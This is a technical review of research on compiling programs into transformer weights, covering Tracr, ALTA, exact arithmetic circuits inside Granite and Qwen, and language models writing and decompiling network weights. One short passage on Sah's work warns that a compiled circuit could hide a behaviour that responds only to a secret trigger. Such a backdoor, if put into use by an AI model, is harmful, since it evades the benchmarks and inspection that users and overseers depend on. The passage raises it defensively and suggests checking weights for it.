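RASP lets a programmer combine selectors with AND, OR and NOT, but Tracr allows this only in simple cases. AND alone would be feasible. If we add the scores of two selectors, positions that both select get 2 and all others get at most 1, so a large multiplier sends all the attention to the right positions. The same sum fails for OR, which should treat positions chosen by one selector or both equally. After multiplication by 100, softmax ignores a position that scores 1 when another scores 2. Lindner and colleagues proved that, when the selectors use separate variables, no other choice of weights fixes this except for a few special kinds of selector. The programmer can get round the problem by having an MLP store pairs of values first, but the number of entries multiplies, so two variables with 10 values each need 100.

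The two encodings also restrict programs. Attention can compare only categorical variables. A head that averages over several positions needs numerical values, because the average of two one-hot vectors is not a one-hot vector. The programmer therefore has to state which encoding each variable uses. To compute a function of a numerical variable, Tracr builds an MLP that divides the input into small ranges and returns a value for each. The result is an approximation, although Tracr can centre the ranges on the values that occur.

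Compiled models also leave out layer normalisation, a step in most language models that rescales each position's vector to a standard size. Rescaling would distort numerical variables, because the size of the vector depends on everything else in it. In the example, dividing each final vector by its length would change the fraction at position 0 to 0.45 and the fraction at position 2 to 0.32, making their ratio 0.71 instead of 2/3.

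Even with these restrictions, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, after rewriting a few of them.

### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

A compiled transformer is easier to read than a trained one. Each variable sits in its own labelled entries, most weights are 0, and attention is either evenly shared or absent. Trained models seem to use the same entries for several purposes, and their attention can be divided in any proportions. They also usually output probabilities for the next token, and RASP has no way to express a component that makes one token slightly more likely. For these reasons Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar" for interpretability methods.

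The Tracr paper describes an attempt to make compiled models more realistic by producing superposition, which means storing more features than a vector has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is on, reading the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and an MLP that replaces negative numbers with 0 recovers 1, 0 and 0. When two features are on together, each reads as ½ instead of 1. Overlap therefore does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

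In the experiment, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream with a learned matrix. The matrix compressed each layer's output into fewer entries when the layer wrote to the stream, and expanded the contents again when a layer read from it. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only this matrix for 300,000 steps. The training penalised differences from the compiled model in both the final output and the output of each layer.

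The model for the fraction program could shrink from 14 entries to 6 with essentially no loss of accuracy, but got worse below 6. In the 8-entry version that Lindner and colleagues examined closely, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the entry for the token "x" mostly kept their own dimensions, while the entries for the other letters, which the program doesn't need, disappeared. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most, did not separate the needed features from the unneeded ones in this way. The index entries overlapped, as the 120-degree example would suggest, since a position has only one index. The directions for `is_x` and the token "x" also overlapped partly, probably because the two carry the same information.

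A second test used a program for sorting tokens without duplicates. The program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, which gives the token's place in the sorted order, and a head then moves it there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.) The difference came from the target position, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot vector and the compressed model seems to store as a single number.

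So the program no longer described the network exactly, even though the training changed only one table and rewarded agreement at every layer. The compressed model's sorted output still nearly matched the program's, but the model represented the target position differently.

### ALTA: loops and rules

Tracr is limited for larger programs because it has no loops and its lookup tables grow with the number of combinations of their inputs. For example, an MLP might have to check whether a string of N characters, each with K possible values, is one of V words. A full table needs K^N hidden units, although V rules would be enough. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) addresses both limits with a new language and compiler.

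An ALTA program has variables, attention heads and a set of rules for the MLP. To loop, it uses the same weights in every layer, and it can keep adding layers until every position has finished. Transformers with this design are known as Universal Transformers. One ALTA program computes the parity of a string of bits. Each position holds a running parity, which starts as its own bit, and a mark showing whether it is done, which at first only the first position has. In each layer, a position that isn't done checks the position to its left. If that one is done, the position combines the two parities and marks itself done. For the input "1 0 1":

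| | Parity at each position | Done |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 0, 1 | yes, no, no |
| After layer 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes, yes, no |
| After layer 2 | 1, 1, 0 | yes, yes, yes |

The last position ends with 0 because the input has an even number of 1s. An input of length N takes N − 1 layers. This is consistent with the proof that C-RASP cannot compute parity, because a C-RASP program has a fixed depth, and here the depth grows with the input.

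Each rule becomes one hidden unit in the MLP. The rule that applies at the last position in layer 2 has four conditions: this position is not done, the left one is done, the left parity is 1, and this parity is 1. The unit adds 1 for each condition that holds, subtracts 3, and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so it outputs 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. This is close to Towell and Shavlik's recipe for AND, with a different threshold. When the unit outputs 1, the second table of weights subtracts 1 from the entry for "parity is 1" and adds 1 to the entry for "parity is 0". The whole program needs seven rules, four of which only clear the values that attention brought in so the next layer can write new ones.

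Shaw and colleagues also compiled a program for adding whole numbers, which needs two more layers than the longer number has digits. The compiled model was right on every sampled pair of numbers with up to 50 digits. Their largest example solves SCAN, a benchmark in which a model must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions such as JUMP JUMP. The program builds a parse tree of the command and walks through it to produce the actions. The compiled model gets every example in the dataset right, using up to 512 layers. The program has more than 10^60 possible combinations of variable values, but the model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP.

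ALTA keeps most of Tracr's restrictions. It has limited support for numerical computation, cannot represent probabilities over outputs, and leaves out layer normalisation.

### Solutions that compile but that training does not find

The compiled models prove that suitable weights exist, so Shaw and colleagues could ask whether training would find them. They trained transformers on parity with inputs of up to 20 bits and tested them on 21 to 40 bits, using 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and two ways of encoding position. All eight combinations reached 100% accuracy on the training lengths but only 49% to 65% on longer inputs. On inputs with more than 20 ones, accuracy was about 50%, or chance. The models that did somewhat better on long inputs seem to have counted the ones and memorised which counts are odd. Once an input had slightly more than 20 ones, they gave the same answer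 for every input with that count.

To find out why, Shaw and colleagues gave the network more help. They ran an ALTA program on the training inputs, recorded every variable before and after each MLP, and trained an MLP to reproduce those steps. They compiled the remaining weights. They did this for three parity programs, all of which are 100% accurate when compiled:

| Program | Accuracy on longer inputs | Accuracy with more than 20 ones |
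|---|---|---|
| Step through the positions, reading "the position to the left" | 100% | 100% |
| Step through the positions, looking them up by number | 52% | 51% |
| Count the ones, then look up whether the count is odd | 78% | 50% |

The second and third programs depend on weights that the training inputs never use, such as the vector for position 25 or the rule for a count of 25. These weights don't affect the training error, so the data can't determine them. Shaw and colleagues proved a version of this for training that also penalises large weights. If some rule or condition is unnecessary on the training data, the compiled MLP weights are not a strict local optimum, because shrinking an unused weight lowers the penalty without adding error. If every rule and condition is necessary, changing any single weight slightly increases the loss. Training could then settle on the compiled weights,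 but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will reach them.

This explains the second and third rows but not the failure of ordinary training, because the first program passes the test and a transformer with shared weights and enough layers could in principle have learned it. Ordinary training also failed on SCAN. The rules that the SCAN program uses on the training examples are enough to solve the hardest test sets, which contain longer commands or new combinations of familiar parts. But transformers trained on the same examples never got more than 13% of those test sets right, and adding layers, up to 256 in each of their two halves, didn't help.

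Zhou and colleagues' conjecture assumes that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the data. These results complicate it, at least if we measure length by the number of ALTA rules. The stepwise parity program has 7 rules and the counting program has 31, even when cut down to what the training data require, yet ordinary training produced behaviour closer to the counting program. Shaw and colleagues speculate, based on two tasks, that training favours algorithms that take few layers. The counting program needs one layer, and even two-layer transformers fitted the SCAN training set.

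A possible remedy is to change the training objective. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried an objective that adds the number of bits needed to describe the model's weights to the number needed to describe the correct answers to someone who already has the model. Ordinary training counts only the second. Weights that cluster around a few values take few bits to describe, so a network that follows a short program should score well under the new objective.

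The study proves that some objectives of this kind compress any dataset as well as the best possible program would, up to a constant, as the size of the transformer grows without limit. The proof uses ALTA to compile an interpreter into the weights, and extra tokens at the front of the input hold the program to run. The guarantee applies to the best possible weights, which training may not find.

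They tested this on parity, again training on up to 20 bits and testing on 21 to 40. The transformer had 42 layers, and networks that deep would not train on this task without some form of normalisation. They therefore changed the ALTA compiler to suit a different kind of normalisation, the tanh function, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The modified compiler encoded one-hot entries as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and used larger weights to keep the values close to those limits.

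| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the answers | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled with ALTA | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The compiled solution scores far better on the objective, needing about 3,000 times fewer bits than the solution that training reached from random weights. The difficulty is finding it. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network that learns to copy four bits. In the hand-built solution, the weights cluster tightly around several values. Training from random weights settled on a single broad cluster, so each weight takes many bits to describe. They call this one possible cause. Replacing the optimiser, Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent gave 49.6% on longer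 inputs. Another training procedure might still reach the compiled solution, because they did not search exhaustively through the possible starting points. The theory also applies to very large models rather than to a small one trained on a single artificial task.

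## Compiling exact programs into language models

Tracr and ALTA build a separate small transformer for each program, and that transformer can do nothing else. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) instead worked out weights for a transformer that acts as a general-purpose computer. It takes the program as part of its input, so its weights stay the same whatever program it runs.

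The input that Giannou and colleagues designed contains a scratchpad, a memory for data and a list of instructions. The scratchpad holds a program counter (the number of the current instruction), a copy of that instruction and copies of the data it uses. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction and updates the counter, and a loop feeds the output back in as the next input. A conditional branch can set the counter to a different instruction. The number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the program.

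### Percepta's WebAssembly machine

A language model can't overwrite its input like this, because it only adds new tokens at the end. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), a blog post for the company Percepta, describes a transformer that runs programs within this limit. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set. An ordinary compiler turns a C program into WebAssembly instructions. The transformer takes these as tokens, then appends a trace, a record of what each instruction did.

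For the sum 3 + 5, the first part of the trace looks like this:

| Instruction | Number written | Change in stack depth | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 3 | +1 | 3 |
| Push 5 | 5 | +1 | 3, 5 |
| Add | 8 | −1 | 8 |

Each row takes five tokens, four for the bytes of the number and one for the change in depth. The transformer then outputs 8 and a token that halts the program.

To carry out the addition, the transformer needs the top two numbers on the stack, but the stack exists only as entries scattered through the trace. An attention head can recover the current depth by averaging all the changes in depth so far and multiplying by the number of changes. After the addition, for example, the changes are +1, +1 and −1, which average 1/3, and multiplying by three gives a depth of 1. RASP programs count in a similar way.

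Other heads look up the number stored at a given depth. Each entry stored at index j has the key (2j, −j²), and a search for index i uses the query (i, 1). Their dot product, the entry's score, is 2ij − j², which is largest when j = i. (A copy of the post omits the minus sign, but without it the search would always pick the largest index.) With entries at 1, 2 and 3 and a search for 2, the scores are 3, 4 and 3. Softmax would give the correct entry only 58% of the attention, so Percepta's fast method reads just the entry with the highest score.

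Keys with two numbers also make the search fast. Each key is a point in a plane, and the key with the highest score always lies on the convex hull, or outline, of the set. The program running the transformer keeps this hull up to date, so it can find the highest-scoring key in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the trace's length. After a million tokens, that is roughly 20 steps, whereas ordinary attention would compute a million scores.

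Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU, millions of correct steps, and 100% accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles, one of which took just under three minutes. He doesn't say how many puzzles he tested. He also claims that the transformer is correct whenever the compiled Sudoku solver is, so a proof that the solver is correct would also cover the transformer, but the post doesn't prove this claim. Percepta has published code for compiling programs into weights, so other researchers can check the construction. The network in the post has 7 layers and 36 entries per position, which is far too small for a general language model.

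### Why Tracr's method fails in working language models

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) tried to add exact arithmetic to two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. The paper is an unreviewed November preprint by one independent researcher. Sah identifies several features of these models that violate Tracr's assumptions.

Both models use layer normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. If normalisation divides a vector by 10, an AND unit designed for two inputs of 1 gets a sum of 0.2, which is below its threshold of 1.5, so it stays off. A compiler can't determine in advance the divisor, which can vary more than 250-fold.

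The MLPs also cause problems. A gated MLP computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the two. In the models Sah studied, it has no constant terms to serve as fixed thresholds. When normalisation shrinks the input by some factor, the output shrinks by roughly the square of that factor. Sah proved that no single layer of this kind can act as an on-off threshold at every input scale.

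Tracr also gives each position its own entry, so a query can select a particular index. Many current models instead use rotary positions, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two positions. When Sah gave all the rotation frequencies in Granite positive weights, wrong distances still scored at least 0.61, compared with 1 for the right distance, so some attention went to the wrong tokens.

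Finally, a trained model has no empty space in its residual stream, because its activity varies along every direction. Sah tried clearing some room in Granite for the arithmetic circuit. The arithmetic mostly worked, with 97.5% of answers correct, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14.3 to 1,743. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

### Adding entries and cancelling the scale

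Sah therefore widened the residual stream. Both models originally had 2,560 entries per position, and he added 1,140 to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen. The circuit uses only the new entries, and no weights connect them to the old ones until the circuit produces its answer.

The two parts still affect each other through normalisation, which in Granite now averages over 3,700 entries instead of 2,560. To compensate, Sah multiplies the original normalisation weights by the square root of 2,560/3,700, or about 0.83. Without the corresponding correction, Qwen's score on a set of science questions fell from 92.7% to 38.5%.

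To cancel the unknown scale, the circuit carries a reference value next to each signal. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change, and the circuit only needs to divide one by the other. Sah does this with a row of MLP units that each multiply the reference by a different constant, each e^0.55 (about 1.73) times the one before. A unit contributes most when this product is around 2 or 3 and almost nothing when it is much smaller or larger.

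Suppose units 0, 1 and 2 supply 18%, 30% and 29% of the answer. If normalisation multiplies the signal and the reference by 1.73, the same three shares come from units −1, 0 and 1, and the total stays the same. For scales between these steps, Sah proved that the spacing causes a relative error of less than 0.00001, as long as the row has enough units at both ends.

Computing a threshold takes two layers. The first produces a number that is large if the signal exceeds the threshold and close to 0 otherwise. The second divides that number by itself, which gives 1 if the number is large. A number close to 0 falls outside the range that the row of units covers, and the result is close to 0.

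For attention, Sah gives some of the rotation frequencies negative weights, so that the right distance scores 1 and every other distance up to 1,024 scores below −0.35. If there is nothing to fetch, a position attends to itself and reads 0. The reference moves with the signal, so the receiving position can cancel the sending position's scale. Three quarters of Qwen's layers use a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet instead of attention, and Sah moves signals through some of those layers.

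### Results on six-digit arithmetic

Sah tested both models on 1,200 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with whole numbers of up to six digits. On the part of each answer that the circuit produces, Granite got 99.17% right and Qwen 100%. Granite sometimes continues after the circuit has stopped and adds a decimal part. When Sah counted that as a mistake, Granite got 90.75% right and Qwen 99.5%.

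In the abstract, Sah compares 99.17% and 100% with 42.2% and 61.7% for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that he trained on 12,800 examples while the original weights stayed fixed. The adapters' figures come from a different table, which also has results for the circuits and the unmodified models:

| Model | Unmodified | Trained adapter | Compiled circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 24.7% | 42.2% | 96.7% |
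| Qwen 3.5 4B | 73.7% | 61.7% | 99.7% |

The circuits still perform clearly better, but the adapter, which Sah trained for only 400 steps, made Qwen worse at arithmetic, so it is a weak baseline. Sending the problems to an ordinary Python program gave 100% accuracy, so the circuits are useful mainly where a model can't call outside software.

The circuits add 1.33 million active weights to Granite and 2.39 million to Qwen, less than 0.06% of each model's total. On 4,392 reasoning and reading questions, Granite's accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.9% and Qwen's from 66.1% to 66.4%. The circuits did not switch on for any of 11,134 prompts outside their domain.

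The guarantees depend on the precision of the computer's arithmetic. To decide how much to carry, the circuit compares a whole number with thresholds such as 9.5 and 19.5, so an error below 0.5 doesn't change the carry. Sah proved that with 32-bit numbers the error stays below 0.15 for values up to 81. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, where the worst-case error can exceed 0.5 for values above 28 and reach 1.43 at 81. Sah therefore observed exact results in bfloat16 but did not prove that they are guaranteed. Granite's ten mistakes in the 1,200 problems disappeared when the circuit ran in 32 bits.

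Rounding weights is a common way to save memory, but it made the circuit's values wrong by as much as 37 at 8 bits and 81 at 4 bits. Sah's remedy is to compress only the language model and keep the circuit in 32 bits. Some compiler settings that approximate arithmetic for speed also break the exact zeros that keep the circuit inactive on other text.

Sah warns that this silence could also hide a harmful behaviour. If someone compiled in one that responds only to a secret trigger, ordinary benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal it. He recommends inspecting the weights for signs of added circuits, such as tables wider than the published design.

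### Training a model to follow a program

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) wrote three RASP programs, compiled them into transformers with Tracr, and used those transformers as training targets for GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model. The programs count the letter "x", add two whole numbers, and check whether each kind of bracket balances separately, so "[(])" passes.

The training rewards correct answers and penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text. It also penalises the model if a learned table can't turn its residual stream into the compiled program's, layer by layer. To make the model depend on the program's variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto also replace everything else in the residual stream after the last matched layer with values from a different example.

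The trained models got 99.9% of bracket problems right, 99.2% of counting problems and 95.0% of additions. Models fine-tuned without the program did slightly better on all three. But the learned table let Vergara-Browne and Soto read the program's variables in the model, and adding noise to those variables harmed accuracy much more than adding noise elsewhere.

If the model had fully adopted the program, it should also work on unfamiliar inputs that the program handles. The results varied by task:

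| Test on unfamiliar inputs | Trained towards the program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Counting, three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

Some of the study's tests fall outside what the compiled programs can do, but Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data. A proof about the RASP program would therefore not apply to the trained model. Sah's method avoids this problem by directly copying the circuit into the weights.

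### Compiling one network into another

Several projects have compiled whole processors into the openly available Qwen models. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) lists Qwenputer, which adds a 32-bit processor to a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, and QwenPU, which extends Qwenputer with a unit that handles several numbers at once. Two related projects compile a parallel processor (qwenGPU) and a file system (qwenFS).

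QwenPU can run a small story-writing network called stories260K as a program, but the host, a large language model, needs about 25,000 tokens of internal computation for each character of the story. In an unreviewed preprint of November 2026, Chawla and Dhiman cut this to one token by compiling the story-writing network itself.

They first had to train a network that would be easy to compile. Bfloat16 represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly but skips some outside that range, so each hidden unit in their network has small whole-number weights, possible sums that span at most 511, and an output of only 0 or 1. The output is 1 when the sum z reaches the threshold θ. Two ordinary units, which replace negative results with 0, can reproduce this exactly. The first computes z − θ + 1, the second computes z − θ, and subtracting the second output from the first gives the answer. With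 a threshold of 3, a sum of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a sum of 3 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1.

The network predicts the next character from the last 16 characters and eight memory lookups. Each lookup finds which character followed the current few characters when they last appeared in the story. The network has 5.7 million weights and fills 40 new layers placed before the 24 layers of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. While the circuit writes a story, it mutes the original layers.

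The compiled network produced the same text as a separate whole-number version in runs of 300 characters. The host gave the same reply as before on 15 of 16 ordinary prompts. It correctly decided whether to call the story writer for 56 of 60 messages, and one of its four mistakes was sending the story writer a request for a haiku.

The constraints on training made the network's predictions worse. On 2,000 unseen stories, it needed 1.145 bits per character against 0.894 for stories260K, so it typically gave the correct next character a probability of about 0.45 instead of 0.54. Its stories lose track of their characters within a few sentences. The merged model takes up 18.1 gigabytes, and Chawla and Dhiman have not shown that it is faster or more efficient than running the small network separately.

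In this case, compiling copies a trained network exactly. But the network has no readable rules, so a person still can't predict its stories by reading the source.

### Turning a plain-language request into weights

In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) use "compile" more loosely. Their system handles tasks that are hard to write exact rules for, such as deciding whether a message is urgent. A language model with 4 billion weights rewrites the user's request as a clearer description with a few examples. A second model of the same size reads both versions and produces a LoRA adapter for a much smaller model, which then does the task.

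The second model builds the adapter's 38.5 million numbers from shared building blocks. Training creates 64 of these blocks for each kind of weight table, and the second model sets how much of each to use in every layer of the small model. It learned to do this from 10 million examples that GPT-5.2 generated. The small model's own weights never change, so a user can keep one copy and switch between adapters of about 23 megabytes each.

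On unseen tasks from the same generated collection, a model with 0.6 billion weights got 73.8% right with the adapters and 9.8% without them. A model with 32 billion weights that received only the request got 68.7%. The small model lost its advantage on 1,618 requests that came from real users rather than GPT-5.2, scoring 50.7% to the large model's 51.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model write Python code for 100 of the generated tasks, with four test inputs each. The code failed all four inputs on 33 tasks, and the adapters got 63.6% of those 132 inputs right. This supports using weights for tasks that are hard to capture in exact rules, but the comparison is one-sided because it includes only tasks where the Python code failed every input.

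This process never involves an explicit program, so a compiler has no rule to preserve. A user can read the rewritten request, but it doesn't determine what the adapter does on a given input. Testing is the only way to gain confidence in an adapter, as it is for weights that language models edit directly.

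## Language models that write and read network weights

A compiler such as Tracr needs a finished program as its input. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead described a task to GPT-6 Astra, a language model OpenAI released in September 2026, and asked it to write a network's weights itself. They also asked Astra to work out what existing networks do by reading their weights, and to repair faulty networks. They published the results as a blog post on 2 November.

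The day after the post appeared, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London began three days of work to repeat and extend its experiments. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main results but found that the models' abilities to write and read weights are both narrower than the post suggests. Their note is itself preliminary. Most of its figures come from one to five runs, and most of the code was written by Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that they were also testing.

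### A Breakout network in one reply

In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into bricks. Takehi and colleagues used a miniature version on a 10 × 10 board. The network has 600 inputs, one for each of six kinds of object on each of the 100 squares, two hidden layers of 32 units, and six outputs, one per action. Including the constant terms, it has 20,486 weights, which all started at zero.

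Astra received the rules, the game's source code and a description of the inputs and outputs. It had to give the weights in a single reply without tools, so it couldn't run code, train the network or try it out. Takehi and colleagues compared the result with networks of the same shape that they had trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that lets a network play and strengthens the choices that led to more reward. They did the same for two other games:

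| Game | Astra's network, original post | Astra's networks, replication average | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 457 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 89 |

In the replication, the three Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The PPO scores are probably too low to be a fair measure of what training can do. Goworek and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which tuned PPO scored 679 on miniature Breakout, although its setup and scoring may differ.

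To test whether Astra had memorised a Breakout network from its training data, Goworek and colleagues made two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's network for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. The networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both, so it was evidently working from the game's code. Opus 5.5 could also do the task, and two of its three networks for the left-right swapped game scored about 450. But in five of nine runs it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never wrote the weights.

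Astra's network in the original post uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these units track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls. For example, a ball in column 3 that is four rows above the paddle and moving diagonally to the right will land in column 7. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks.

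In a network trained on the same game, PPO sets nearly all the weights. Their typical size is 0.08, and none is larger than 9. The weights that Astra set are much larger, with a typical size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000.

### Programs first, then weights

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, objected that the post had no obvious baseline, namely the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues supplied one. They gave several models the same prompt but asked for a Python program instead of weights, and averaged the scores over 1,000 games:

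| Model | Released | Breakout program | Breakout network | Asterix program | Asterix network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

Each program score comes from one program, so the differences between models are rough. The score of 112 for Opus 5.5 counts two runs that produced no weights as zero, and the one network it finished scored 336. Still, every model's programs beat its networks, and the July models could already write a strong strategy for at least one game while their networks remained weak. Astra added the ability to translate a strategy into weights, but its networks scored only half to two-thirds as high as its programs.

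Nobody outside the companies knows where this ability came from. Goworek and colleagues suspect it is a side effect of further training on coding tasks. They note that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra split the same twelve texts into the same numbers of tokens, as did three recent Claude models. This would fit further training of an existing model rather than training of a new one. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks the ability probably emerged because Astra had been trained on people's earlier experiments of this kind.

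### Turning the network back into Python

If Astra compiles a strategy into weights, someone should be able to recover the strategy from the weights. Goworek and colleagues gave the Breakout network to two agents, one running Opus 5.5 and the other Astra, and asked each to rewrite it as a Python program. The agents had the game's rules and source code and could analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. This was not technically enforced, but another agent checked afterwards and found no violations.

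Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. The programs and the network each averaged 502.9 over 1,000 games. The two agents described the network's workings the same way, and their descriptions matched the design notes Astra gave when it wrote the weights.

The agents succeeded even when told nothing about the game. They inferred that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. Decompiling also worked on bad networks. Programs recovered from networks that scored 336, 14 and 1 matched those networks in every tested state, including their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which can't write a strong Breakout network, decompiled Astra's network without error.

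The programs recovered from Astra's network match it even on impossible boards, while those recovered from Opus 5.5's network match it only on boards that can occur in a game. Goworek and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the weights. The decision units in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000, which always turn a unit fully on or fully off. Those in Opus 5.5's network have weights of about 3, which leave units partly on.

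A simplified unit shows the effect. Suppose it should switch on if there is a ball in a certain region, and it uses the S-shaped logistic function with a threshold of half a weight:

| Balls in the region | Output with a weight of 3 | Output with a weight of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1 |

A real game has only one ball, so the unit with a weight of 3 produces only two values, and a rule with two cases describes it exactly. A board with two balls produces a third value, 0.99, which can change the result of a close choice between two moves. With a weight of 200, the rule "on if there is at least one ball" holds for any number of balls, apart from negligible errors.

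This difference affects how widely a proof about the program would apply. The 600 on-off inputs have about 10^180 combinations, and 49,189 is a negligible share of them. For Astra's network, someone could use the weights to reason about a few units that are always on or off, and the argument would cover boards that nobody tested. For the other network, the argument would also have to establish which boards can occur.

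### Tasks without a short program

A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but people train most networks for tasks that no one knows how to reduce to a few rules. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra, under the same conditions, to write a network that recognises handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixel images. Astra saw none of the images.

| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
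| Astra's written networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network of the same shape on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so Astra turned a general idea of what digits look like into working weights. The networks' first layer detects features such as strokes and loops, and the second compares them with several hand-designed versions of each digit. The networks recognised 74% to 86% of 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of 9s. Astra did equally well on digits rotated by a quarter turn (49.4%), which suggests that it hadn't memorised a digit network. This is only one task, but a few lines of averaging code scored higher than Astra.

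Factual questions are also hard to reduce to a short program, because a model must store many facts. In the preprint *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) studied this case using science questions with four answer choices. They argue that transformers became popular because they train well and run fast on graphics processors, and that the first reason no longer applies when a language model writes the weights directly. Three models, Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote weights either for existing network designs or for ones they designed themselves. Unlike Astra in the Breakout experiment, they could run code and correct their mistakes. Each saw ten example questions.

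None of the three chose to build a transformer. Each wrote facts as plain sentences, and a script turned each sentence into one row of a table. In Opus 5.5's first version, the table has 4,288 rows and groups words with the same meaning into 3,368 concepts. For each answer option, the model finds the fact that best connects it with the question. It scores each fact by multiplying the number of concepts the fact shares with the question by the number it shares with the option.

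In the question "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", one option is "hollow bones". One stored fact is that hollow bones make birds light so they can fly. If every concept counted as 1, this fact would score 2 × 2 = 4, because it shares "bird" and "fly" with the question and "hollow" and "bones" with the option. A fact about webbed feet might share "feet" with another option but nothing with the question, so it would score 0. The real table gives rarer concepts more weight and adds rules for things like negation. In that table, the best fact for "hollow bones" scores 70, while the other options score 13 to 22.

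| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer, trained from random weights on 3,358 questions | 29.8% |
| Two-layer transformer, weights written by Opus 5.5 | 36.1% |
| Opus 5.5's own design, first version | 50.8% |
| Opus 5.5's own design, fifth version | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model already trained on text, then on the questions | 82.1% |

Opus 5.5 did better when it wrote weights for 15 larger existing designs, averaging 43.1%, but its own much smaller model still beat the most accurate transformer among them. The last row shows how far all the written models fall short of models trained in the ordinary way on large amounts of text.

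The table is also easier to correct. When Ok and Lee removed one random line from one of the models with a written table and rebuilt it, an average of only 0.5 to 1.8 of the 3,530 test answers changed. Keeping only the best fact for each option lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 49.1%, so most answers depend on one sentence that a person can read. When Opus 5.5 wrote the same facts into a transformer, the transformer did worse than a keyword search through the sentences. Ok and Lee think the facts interfere with each other because a transformer stores them in dense vectors that overlap.

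The tables slow the model down because it checks every fact for every question. Ok and Lee therefore designed a version that takes the 16 strongest concepts in a question and looks up each of their 120 pairs directly. This version is up to 17 times faster than a transformer of the same size, and its accuracy is within about three percentage points of that of the slower tables.

### Editing networks, with and without tools

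Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair networks. In one experiment, a trained network that steers a simulated car had to back up before jumping over an obstacle, and it failed all 256 attempts. Astra read the weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights. The edited network succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts.

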